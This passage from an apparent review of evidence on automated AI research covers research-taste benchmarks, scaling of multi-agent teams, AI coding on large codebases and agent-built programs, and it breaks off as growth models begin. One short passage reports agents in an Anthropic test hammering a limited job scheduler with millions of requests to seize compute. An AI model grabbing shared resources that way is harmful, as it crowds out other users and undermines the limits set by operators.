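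| | Owen and Bye | Jaffe and Sherburn |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Invent a new training method | Improve the score on a set problem |
| Computing budget per attempt | 3,000 GPU-hours | 40 GPU-hours |
| Who writes the code | The model under test | A separate coding agent |
| Human standard | A successful published method | The best of at least two experts with the same budget |
| Best result | 15% of the human gain, for models new to the method | 2.3 times the expert's efficiency |

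The main difference is whether the task needs a new idea. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the literature in 540 of the models' submissions or in about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts did not invent any either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a known part. A model can therefore beat the experts on TasteVal by searching efficiently among known methods, but that is not enough to invent something comparable to SDPO.

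The human standards also differ. Owen and Bye chose SDPO, a method that had already succeeded, while many other human attempts presumably failed. A typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched SDPO either. TasteVal's experts, by contrast, had to produce something on demand, whether or not they had a good idea at the time.

TasteVal also provides a quick, reliable score after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54 times. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts had worked with the score, so 0.54 probably understates the model's relative efficiency.

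Using a separate coding agent seems to explain less of the gap. Opus 4.8 reached 84% of the expert's efficiency with the separate coder and 80% when it also did the coding itself. But TasteVal's tasks fit on one GPU, and programming may matter more in larger projects.

Judgement also includes choosing the problem, which TasteVal leaves out. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had six models propose 415 small follow-up experiments to recent papers and rank them. AI auditors judged 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, but judged only 73 of those to be also non-obvious and beyond the original paper. The models' top choices were not measurably better than the experiments they had listed first. If a model proposes many worthwhile experiments but can't tell which are best, running more copies means testing more of the list, which takes experiment compute.

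## Experiments with teams of AI agents

Experimenters can measure directly how much adding copies of a model helps. They keep the task and the model fixed, vary the number of agents or how they communicate, and compare the results with those of a single agent. The measured benefit depends heavily on how much compute the team and the single agent each get.

| Comparison | Total computing | What it measures |
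|---|---|---|
| A team against one agent with the same total budget | Equal | Whether it pays to split a budget |
| A team against the same number of agents working alone | Roughly equal | Whether communication helps |
| A large team against a small one over the same time | Grows with the team | How much extra agents add |

The scaling exponent applies to the comparison over a fixed time, which shows how much more a company gets done when it runs more agents. A comparison at equal budget can't show this, because each agent gets a smaller share of the budget as the team grows.

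### Teams on a fixed budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison at equal budget. The revised version covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and one of five arrangements. The baseline is a single agent. In the independent arrangement, several agents work alone and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. A centralised team has a coordinator that assigns and reviews work, a decentralised team debates directly, and a hybrid team has a coordinator and also debates directly.

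The table gives the change in success rate relative to the single agent:

| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on the web) | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
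| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |

The average change over all benchmarks and team arrangements was −0.3%, but few individual results were close to that. The logs show the reasons for the most extreme results. To craft a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the materials and crafts the object. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulation and news while others read company filings or assessed operations, and the coordinator combined their findings.

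Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The table roughly fits this, except for Workbench. But the six benchmarks differ in many ways besides difficulty. PlanCraft's steps, for example, would have to happen in order even if the model were worse at them. The statistical interaction behind the threshold also narrowly lost significance when Kim and colleagues corrected for testing 19 predictors at once. A threshold on success rates is also awkward to apply to research, because an agent that finds a better training method can go on to look for another, so it never runs out of room to improve as it would on a test with a maximum score.

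Kim and colleagues estimated from the agents' logs how much extra computational work coordination failures caused. This measure, which they call error amplification, was 17.2 times for independent agents and 4.4 times for teams with a central coordinator. It doesn't measure how often agents failed. Independent agents succeeded on 37.0% of tasks and single agents on 46.6%, so independent agents failed about 1.2 times as often. Centralised teams failed almost exactly as often as single agents. After controlling for other features of the teams, the study found no significant overall link between error amplification and performance.

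They also fitted a 20-parameter formula to predict how well an arrangement of agents would perform. On configurations not used in the fitting, it explained 37% of the variation in performance (R² = 0.373). A formula with only four parameters, based on the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%. The number of agents had no significant effect of its own. The study is good evidence that the task matters a great deal, but it only weakly supports any general law of team size.

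The study's small token budget also limits how far its results apply. Each trial used about 4,800 tokens of reasoning on average, so a team of four had about 1,200 tokens per agent, perhaps 900 words, to understand the task, do the work and talk to the others. Kim and colleagues infer a "hard resource ceiling" beyond three or four agents, because the number of turns grew as roughly the 1.7th power of team size. That ceiling applies to teams on this budget. AI agents doing research work for hours or days, so a few hundred words of coordination would be a tiny share of the tokens they use.

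### Three claims about team size

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found much larger losses in teams of up to 100 agents. Each agent received an equal share of the data for a problem, and the agents had to exchange messages to solve it. The problems had three levels of difficulty. In the easiest, such as finding the largest number, each agent could report one result to another agent. The middle level required exchanges between neighbours, and the hardest included sorting a list whose parts were spread across the whole team.

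For one of the three models, the success rate of two agents was 15% to 49% lower, in relative terms, than that of a single agent that saw all the data. With fifty agents, it was 80% to 100% lower on the two harder levels. The agents often collected most of the right information but failed to combine it. On the easiest level, the best model scored 88% for partial correctness but had a success rate of 62%.

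The design makes large teams look worse in several ways:

- A task counts as successful only if every agent submits the right answer. If fifty agents were each right 95% of the time, independently, all of them would be right on only 8% of tasks.
- The data grow with the team, so fifty agents have 25 times as much to combine as two.
- The single agent sees everything. In a shared codebase, so does every member of the team.

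Silo-Bench therefore measures how well agents compute with scattered data, and agents that can read the same files would not suffer the same losses. The weakness it exposes still matters when one agent has learned something that the others have not. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of this in which groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that pointed to the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Pooling knowledge is evidently hard for most models, but much less so for the best one tested.

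*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) claims that performance follows an inverted U, rising and then falling as the team grows. One to eight agents took turns commenting on a question for three rounds, and the first agent then wrote the answer. Larger teams also produce more text to read, so in one experiment Li and colleagues added filler to keep the length constant, and the inverted U remained. In abstract algebra, accuracy rose from 60.8% with two agents to 72.6% with four, then fell to 64.7% with eight.

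These percentages come from 17 questions, each asked three times, so the peak is 37 correct answers out of 51, compared with 31 and 33. A difference of four to six answers could easily be chance. Li and colleagues also apply the inverted U only to systems in which at least two team sizes match or beat the single agent, which excludes systems whose performance falls from the start. The padding experiment is a sensible way to separate the effect of discussion from that of text length. But a multiple-choice question has no work to divide, so the study provides little evidence about agents that can each run a different experiment.

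Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, put the optimum near eight agents. They had teams of 1 to 32 build web applications, such as an online shop or a library system, and divided the total number of tokens by the number of agents. The optimum is the team with the fewest tokens per agent. An invented example shows the difficulty with this measure:

| Agents building the same application | Total tokens | Tokens per agent |
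|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 8 | 400,000 | 50,000 |
| 32 | 2,560,000 | 80,000 |

The team of eight has the best score, although it spent four times as much as one agent on the same product. Adding a ninth agent that did nothing would improve the score further. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures neither quality nor speed. Larger teams did use more tokens in total, which is a real cost, but the optimum of eight has no bearing on how much a team produces.

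Apart from Anthropic's test, these team-size studies all used models well behind the 2026 frontier. The newest models in Kim and colleagues' study were from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Li and colleagues used Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which date from 2024. The results could understate the benefit of teams for newer models, which coordinate better, or overstate it, because newer models also solve more of these short tasks alone.

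### Longer tasks

Teams do better when agents have time to build on one another's results. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave identical agents a shared log of results and failures, with no coordinator or assigned roles. They first tested the agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player must discover. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 because newer models solve these games easily.

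Three communicating agents solved 4.6% of the games and five solved 8.0%. When agents worked alone, the best of three solved 1.4% and the best of five solved 2.2%. Matching the team of three would have taken 13 independent agents, and matching the team of five would have taken 33. These ratios are large partly because independent attempts add little, and the gains came from only four of the 25 games. Still, the team's success rate rose by a factor of 1.74 when its size rose by a factor of 1.67, so there was no sign of a diseconomy of scale with teams this small.

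The independent agents did better at low budgets. The teams overtook them only after about 400,000 output tokens per agent, more than 80 times the average budget for a whole team in Kim and colleagues' study. This difference in budgets probably explains much of the disagreement between the two papers. Communication slows a team down at first and helps only later, when an agent finds something worth copying.

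Park and colleagues also gave agents the small machine-learning problem of shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits while keeping its accuracy at 99.4% or better. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents worked for 96 hours. The best team reached 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for agents working alone and 2,461 for the best known human solution. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, however, two communicating agents did no better than two independent ones. Park and colleagues attribute this to poor feedback, which left the agents unable to tell reliably which of two unfinished solutions was better.

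Splitting a fixed budget among several agents can also improve results. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with four agents that split the same total budget and did not share findings. The four agents did 10% to 21% better on three of the four tasks. They did no better on the fourth, improving the training of a small language model, which is the task closest to AI research. However, each configuration ran only three times.

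Every arrangement eventually stalled, and the number of agents was not the cause. As an agent's record of past attempts grew, it made smaller edits and reasoned less before each one. In a team of four, edits shrank from about 150 lines to 30. Tan and colleagues then erased everything except the best solution and restarted the agents. From the same stalled position on a programming-contest problem, another 30 attempts per agent improved the team's result by 1.4% with its history and by 9.2% without it. The run without history cost about 60% as much. On the model-training task, a team whose agents communicated and had their histories regularly erased finished 2% ahead of the other arrangements. A plateau in an experiment with agents may therefore result from poor memory management, which a company can change in a day.

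### One big team or many small ones

Independent agents on one problem have diminishing returns even when they never lose time to coordination. If an agent's final score follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of *N* attempts is on average about

μ + σ√(2 ln *N*)

when *N* is large. The exact gain over a typical attempt is 1.5σ for ten agents, 2.5σ for a hundred and 3.2σ for a thousand. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, because most of the attempts end up in the bin.

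Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, used this formula to explain results from 12 tasks, several of them in machine learning. Each agent, a copy of the small model Qwen3.8-27B, worked for 12 hours with a program that scored its attempts. Members of a team shared a forum. On one task, classifying the nodes of a graph, the results were:

| Arrangement | Average score out of 100 |
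|---|---|
| One agent | 52.1 |
| Best of ten agents working alone | 69.1 |
| One team of ten | 79.0 |

It would take more than 50 independent agents to match the average team of ten, according to the formula. Teams gained most on tasks where single agents rarely succeeded. When the task was to write machine-checked proofs, the best of 100 independent agents scored 19.0 and the best of ten teams of ten scored 54.8. Giving an agent more time helped much less than adding a teammate. On the graph task, doubling an agent's session from 6 to 12 hours raised the average score by 0.7 points, while adding a second agent and keeping the session at 6 hours raised it by 5.4.

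Wang and colleagues ran teams of up to 100 agents on four tasks, and on all four the team of 100 scored below the team of 64. Ten teams of ten beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30%. The researchers think that agents in a large team copy the current best solution and stop exploring. These results are the clearest evidence that adding agents to one team can lower its output, but the researchers ran each large team size only one to five times. Also, in teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index listed only the newest and unread posts, so agents could easily have missed older findings.

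A research company can avoid some of the loss that the formula describes by giving each team a different problem. Ten teams can then produce ten useful answers, rather than one useful answer and nine that nobody needs, as long as the company has ten problems worth solving.

How a team is organised also matters. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager that assigned all the work, the teams did worse than agents working alone on the three tasks they report, because workers waited for the manager and learned nothing directly from each other. Yet Kim and colleagues got their best result with a coordinator, and Zhang and colleagues' system in the previous section also used one. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) reports that agents with shared findings and specialised roles wrote GPU programs with running times 1.9% to 27.5% shorter than those of independent agents, and up to 33.9% shorter than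 those of agents that shared findings without roles. Because 33.9% is larger than any of the reductions relative to independent agents, sharing without roles must have done worse than not sharing in at least one case. An exponent measured with one arrangement is therefore a poor guide to what a better arrangement could achieve.

### Progress over a fixed time

*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured performance across the widest range of team sizes for current models, running up to 1,024 copies of GPT-5.6 Sol for six hours. The agents had to reproduce existing programs, including the PHP language and the document converter pandoc, by running them and observing their behavior. They could not see the source code or use the internet. Each agent chose its own part of the work, announced it to the others and merged the result into a shared codebase. Hidden tests then compared the copy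 with the original.

| | 1 agent | 8 agents | 32 agents | 128 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed after six hours, average of five programs | 19.3% | 20.7% | 26.5% | 28.8% |
| Time until the copy of pandoc passed 30% of tests | 2 to 6 hours | 90 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |

On pandoc, the share of tests passed rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. Thus 128 times as many agents passed only 1.5 times as many tests. However, the share of tests passed is a poor measure of the work done, because agents pass the easy tests first, each remaining test may need far more work, and the share cannot exceed 100%.

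The time taken to reach the same point is closer to the quantity used in the growth models. On pandoc, 128 agents were between 4 and 12 times as fast as one, which corresponds to a scaling exponent of about 0.3 to 0.5. This estimate is crude because it rests on one program and Zhan and colleagues checked progress only every half hour. They also started the agents 30 seconds apart, so only about 60 of the 128 were running when the team reached that point. The exponent could be higher for agents that all start together.

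Reproducing a program is also easier to divide among agents than research is. Many features are largely independent, and the original program gives the right answer for any input, so an agent can check its work in seconds. The agents don't have to invent anything or wait days for a result.

Some experiments are closer to research but involve far fewer agents. *AutoScientists* (2026) found that every team of up to nine agents beat a single agent on a task about the coronavirus spike protein, but that nine was not the best size for every task. It also tested a fixed team training a small language model with one, two and four GPUs to run its experiments, and the speed rose less than proportionally. Each experiment needed only a few minutes of training, and adding GPUs did not reduce the time the agents spent thinking and handling files. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent tested ways of training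 its own robot, and adding pairs of agents and robots greatly shortened the time needed to find a method that worked.

None of these experiments measures how quickly hundreds of agents advance a broad research programme, in which they must also choose the problems and share limited compute for experiments. Sharing compute could go badly. In one of Anthropic's tests, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. An ordinary scheduler would prevent this, as it does for human researchers.

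### Changes between generations of models

Anthropic also varied the model and team size on a single software project, a text-based fantasy game. Teams of 10 to 80 agents worked for 12 hours and submitted changes to the shared code. With the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of changes that were merged fell steeply as the team grew. With each of these models, the 80-agent team submitted roughly 900 or more changes and merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted.

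Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely by avoiding each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and merged most of their changes. Telling agents to adopt set roles or obey a chief executive made little difference. All the games were bad, so the share of merged changes measures how well the agents combined their work, not whether the work was worth doing.

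The same source compares two ways of searching 15 open-source projects for security flaws. A team of 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and kept finding them at a roughly constant rate. Independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. The team found about three times as many per token, mainly because it was free to choose where to look. About half of its flaws lay outside the directories that the independent agents had to search, and within those directories the two methods were about equally efficient.

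The coordination penalty is unlikely to be a fixed property of the work, since it changes this much between models released within the same year. Training could reduce it further. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) observed that many agent teams depended on elaborate prompts, and predicted that companies would train models for teamwork instead. Zhan and colleagues' 1,024 agents still got their whole method of cooperation from a prompt, which was the same for every agent except for the agent's number.

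## AI agents on large codebases

Records of human maintenance do not show how much longer a typical change takes in a larger system. If AI is less helpful with such changes in larger codebases, automated research would get harder as the automated researchers produced more code. The evidence on AI is newer and includes randomised trials, but few studies vary the size of the codebase while keeping the task the same.

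### METR's trials with developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and METR used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

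Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%.

METR's trial doesn't show that the size of the codebases caused the slowdown, because it included no small projects for comparison. The developers also knew their code extremely well, which left AI less to contribute, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. Earlier experiments found that AI made developers 21% or 56% faster, but those experiments used artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server, so they differ from METR's trial in much more than size. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown, including project size, and found evidence that five contributed.

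METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (the confidence interval runs from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 newcomers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Some of the newcomers' projects were smaller, newer and less mature. If AI helped most on small, young codebases, the newcomers should have gained more than the returning developers, but they gained less. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the size explanation.

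METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Time was also harder to measure because people often worked on something else while an agent ran.

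A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers keep some tasks out of it. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take two hours by hand and 10% less with AI, and two tasks that each take 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to about 18, a saving of 67%. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%. METR believes AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

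METR then surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for extra tasks that were not worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for a minor result. Even the lower figures may be too high. Developers in the first trial had overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points, and METR's own staff, who knew this, reported the smallest gains of any group. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

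### Projects before and after they adopted AI

Project histories can show what happens to code over months, which trials with two-hour tasks cannot. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) matched 806 GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not, and compared how the two groups changed over the same months. If both groups would have changed in the same way without Cursor, any extra change among the adopters is Cursor's effect.

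In the first month, adopters made 55% more commits than expected and added three to five times as many lines. The gain in commits fell to 15% in the second month, and after that neither measure showed a significant gain. The drop in code quality lasted longer. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30%, code complexity (how hard the code is to follow) rose by 42%, and neither returned to its earlier level.

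He et al. suggest that the faster work leaves behind worse code, which then slows the project down. They fitted a second model to test this, and it linked higher complexity and more warnings to less new code the following month. But they estimate that cancelling Cursor's boost would take about a threefold increase in complexity or a fivefold increase in warnings. The actual increases were far smaller, so something else must have ended most of the gain.

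They suspect that many developers stopped using Cursor. Projects did keep a gain in months when someone edited Cursor's settings. This is weaker support than it seems, because editing the settings requires a commit, so those months necessarily had some activity.

Much of the decline in quality also came from having more code. In the second model, which accounted for codebase size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by only 9%. The median project had 3 contributors and 209 commits, so the study mostly covers small projects in their first years.

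Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, repeated the analysis with agents that write whole changes on their own, such as Codex and Claude Code. They separated projects that had never used an AI code editor from those that already had one:

| Average change after adopting agents | No earlier AI editor (401 projects) | Earlier AI editor (117 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% |
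| Lines added | +77% | −6% |
| Checker warnings | +18% | +19% |
| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |

In the right-hand column, only the change in complexity is statistically significant. In the left-hand group, the gain in lines added lasted at least six months, whereas Cursor's gain had faded after two months.

Projects that already had an AI editor were also much busier, with a median of 740 pull requests (proposed changes) against 122. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that review and coordination in these more mature projects absorbed the gains. This comparison comes closest to showing that AI helps less in bigger projects. But they may already have gained most of AI's benefit before adopting agents, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. Complexity in this group was already elevated two months before the projects adopted agents, so agents may not have caused all of the increase.

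*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the projects in the left-hand column. Complexity rose by 53% where the team had stored no instructions for its AI tools in the codebase, and by 27% where it had stored at least a few pages of rules or coding standards. Commits rose substantially in both groups. Careful teams may be more likely to write such instructions, so the instructions themselves may explain only part of the difference.

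Other measures show less damage. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) compared 74 Java projects that adopted agents with 77 that did not, counting structural flaws such as packages that depend on one another in a circle. Adopters' code grew by 13% relative to the others, while the number of flaws hardly changed. Flaws per line fell by 7%, but only because there were more lines. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) studied 37,623 pull requests from five commercial agents and found that developers undid Codex's changes about half as often as changes written by people, though they may have given Codex easier work.

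Some codebases suit agents much better than others, and size is only part of the reason. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that differences between projects account for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests take to resolve. Those differences were larger for agents than for people in the same projects. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis by Russo in which the project still mattered a great deal after accounting for the size and age of its code. It also cites evidence that agents are more common in larger projects than in the smallest ones, which suggests that they have some use there.

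### Large codebases and large tasks

Benchmarks can vary size more directly, and some of them show steep declines:

| Source | Task | Result as size grows |
|---|---|---|
| *RepoMod-Bench* | Translate a whole program | 91.3% of tests passed below 10,000 lines, 15.3% above 50,000 |
| *Large-scale Repository Engineering* | Build a whole program from scratch | Average score 10.3 times lower in the hardest band than in the easiest |
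| *VEX-Bench* | Judge whether a known security flaw affects a program | Best models still at about 85% in the largest programs, of up to 1.9 million lines |

In *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), the agent has to translate the whole program, so larger programs require more work. The work also grows with program size in *Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (2026), because larger programs have more components that must fit together. A person would also find it much harder to translate 50,000 lines than 5,000.

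*VEX-Bench* (2026) keeps the question the same and increases only the size of the surrounding program, from about 44,000 lines to 1.9 million. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 held up well, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed flaws, fell from 83% to 71%. All the models had more trouble explaining *why* a program was or wasn't affected, and their explanations became less stable in large codebases. This task is closer to the work of an AI researcher who needs to change one part of a large system, although diagnosing a problem is easier than fixing it without side effects.

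*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the size of the task matters. Agents received the release notes for the next version of an established Python project and had to make all the changes at once. A typical release changed 21 files in a codebase averaging 78,000 lines. The best model, GPT-5.4, completed 25% of the 48 releases. GPT-5.2 completed 23%, compared with 73% of the single faults in SWE-bench Verified.

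Le and colleagues took their projects from SWE-bench and a related collection, so larger codebases are unlikely to explain the drop. They conclude that agents struggle with sustained work across many files. But much of the drop could arise because a release counts as complete only if every test passes. A model that succeeds at 73% of single changes would get four independent changes all right about 28% of the time, and five about 20% of the time. The drop therefore doesn't prove that agents get worse at each change as the work goes on. In practice, a developer or another agent could test each change separately and retry the ones that failed.

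Reusing code also helps. The system in *Large-scale Repository Engineering* builds programs from reusable components. It scored 0.50 with Claude Sonnet 5, while the same model scored 0.32 in Claude Code, Anthropic's standard coding tool.

### Agents that extend their own code

Most benchmarks start from code that people wrote and organised, but fully automated researchers would mostly work on code written by earlier agents. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) tests this with 36 problems divided into 196 rounds. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. Later rounds add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on the structure of the code, automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that built assumptions about Python into every part of the program in the first round has to rewrite much of it later. The agent starts each round with the existing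 code but no memory of the earlier conversation, and it never sees the tests.

None of the 15 models completed any problem from start to finish. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test, including those from earlier rounds, in 14.8% of rounds. The pass rate for core functions fell from 65% in the first round to 36% in the last, while the average cost of a round rose 2.2-fold. The pass rate for the more exhaustive functional tests fell much less, from 63% to 58%.

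Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy. *Erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. They weight each function by

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

where complexity counts the independent paths through the function, and erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a 100-line function with a complexity of 20 has a mass of 200. Ten 25-line functions with a complexity of 4 also have a combined mass of 200. A program made up of all eleven would have an erosion of 0.5.

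Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts, and verbosity rose in about as many. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 let a program's main function grow from 38 lines to 240 over eight rounds, largely by pasting in near-identical branches. On average, the agents' code scored 0.44 for verbosity and 0.68 for erosion, compared with 0.19 and 0.34 in 473 human-led open-source projects. Human code also deteriorated, but more slowly, and erosion rose in only 53% of the projects. The speeds are hard to compare because each round adds new features, while the human figures come from randomly sampled commits that may be far apart or close together.

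Telling the agents to avoid wordy, over-engineered code reduced erosion by a third to more than half, depending on the model, but did not generally stop the decline from round to round. The models also passed slightly fewer rounds and cost more to run with these instructions.

Newer models have made little progress on the strictest measure. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest such score on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, passing 32 of 196 rounds (16.3%), three more than GPT-5.5 had passed. This may be partly because the hidden tests cover details the agent has to guess, and one wrong guess in an early round also spoils the later ones. Claude Opus 5.5 passed the core tests in 74% of rounds. Some aspects of the code have improved more clearly. At the highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra's code scored 0.16 for verbosity, below the human average, but still scored 0.56 for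 erosion.

Success may fall over successive rounds because later requests are harder, rather than because the agent's earlier code is bad. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) separates these explanations by giving agents the same steps under two conditions, starting each step from either the developers' code or the agent's own earlier code. Orlanski and colleagues report that its pass rates fell from 80% to 38% when agents built on their own code. This difference includes the effects of mistakes carried over from earlier steps as well as poor structure.

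*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) makes a narrower comparison, between what later agents achieve after an agent's accepted change and what they achieve on the developers' version. It also finds that evaluations that start from human code overstate what agents can sustain on their own. Agents' own tests may not catch the problem, because they can contain the same errors as the code (*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, 2026).

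SlopCodeBench is the best evidence for the sceptic in the research on AI coding, though it concerns how agents work more than the size of the program. Its programs start from nothing and are extended over only three to eight rounds, yet they deteriorate. A company that lets agents extend code indefinitely without reorganising it should expect trouble well before a million lines. The company could instead assign some agents to clean up the code, but SlopCodeBench does not test this.

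### Large programs built by agents

In early 2026 three companies described large programs that their agents had written. Anthropic's was a C compiler. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 100,000 lines in two weeks for just under $20,000. Each agent claimed a task by creating a file in a shared folder. This worked while there were many separate tests to fix. When the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, they all hit the same fault, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. The researcher in charge solved this by having an established compiler compile most of the kernel's files, so each agent could look for faults in a different part.

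The finished compiler could build Linux, but the programs it produced ran more slowly than those from the established compiler with all optimisation turned off. New features and fixes often broke existing functions, and Anthropic concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model. Outsiders soon reported that a simple example program failed to compile on their machines because the compiler could not find standard files.

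Cursor had hundreds of agents write a web browser, and they produced more than a million lines of code in about a week. At first the agents all had the same role and locked the files they were using. Twenty agents got only as much done as two or three, because most were waiting for locks. Cursor then divided them into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which carried them out. Developers who downloaded the code found that it did not compile and that it relied on existing libraries for some of a browser's central functions. Cursor later fixed the build.

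OpenAI built an internal product with about a million lines of code, none of them typed by hand. Three engineers, later seven, directed Codex agents for five months and merged about 1,500 pull requests. The team had to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code, until it wrote its standards into the codebase and had agents make regular repairs. The code is private, so outsiders cannot check its quality.

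*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes a company that took over a program of about 241,000 lines built with an AI agent. Many of its defects appeared only under real data and traffic. Five developers, working partly with agents, then made 1,019 commits in four months and deployed new versions on most business days. They recorded their decisions and the explanations they had ruled out so that new agent sessions would not repeat old work. The program was evidently maintainable, though it needed a lot of attention.

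One success shows that agents can reach a given size, so these projects are evidence against any hard limit at 100,000 lines, and probably at a million. Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is larger, but a proof checker verified every step. It takes more than one success to show how quickly cost rises with size. Each company also chose a project it expected to work and to interest readers, and a compiler is an unusually favourable choice because it has a fixed specification, extensive tests and an existing program to compare it with.

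The choice of projects can greatly change the measured effect of adopting an agent. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) lists four projects whose commits rose fivefold, from 151 in the six months before they adopted an agent to 752 in the five months after. It notes that such figures are only descriptive. The four projects had been nearly idle before adoption, averaging about six commits a month each. In Agarwal and colleagues' matched comparison, the gain was at most 36%. To measure the trend as programs grow, a company would have to build programs of 10,000, 100,000 and a million lines with the same model and method, count the failures, and compare the cost of each working feature.

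## Growth models: how large a penalty would stop acceleration

Most forecasts of a software intelligence explosion adapt an equation that economists use for innovation in general. In that equation, the pace of progress depends on how much research people are doing and how much they have already discovered. The dispute about automated research is therefore about the values of two exponents. One measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress at any one time, and the other measures how quickly discoveries get harder to make.

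### The standard model

Let *S* be the level of AI software, which doubles when the same chips can do twice as much AI work, and let *E* be research effort. (COCOMO II and Lera and Sornette's formula use *E* and λ for other things.) Then

growth rate of S = a × E^λ × S^(−β)

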